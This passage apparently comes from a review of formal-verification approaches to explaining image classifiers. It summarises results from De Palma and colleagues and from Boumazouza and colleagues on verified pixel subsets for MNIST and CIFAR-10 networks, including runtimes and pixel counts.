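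De Palma and colleagues divide the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proves can vary without changing the prediction, those for which it finds a change that alters the prediction, and those it can't decide. They let the undecided pixels vary while testing further ones, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction. The method took 74 minutes per image, found such changes for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. In one example, the 207 pixels showed a recognisable way of turning the digit into another. But the prediction is guaranteed only if the undecided pixels stay fixed too, so the pixels that are easy to interpret aren't sufficient by themselves.

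On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, the same approach took almost two hours per image and kept 733 pixels on average, 467 of them with a known harmful change. If these are whole pixels, as in VeriX, they make up more than 70% of the image. The averages for this network come from only three images per dataset. Boumazouza and colleagues also report verified subsets for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which they believe are the first for such an architecture. They acknowledge that their limits become less precise in deeper networks.
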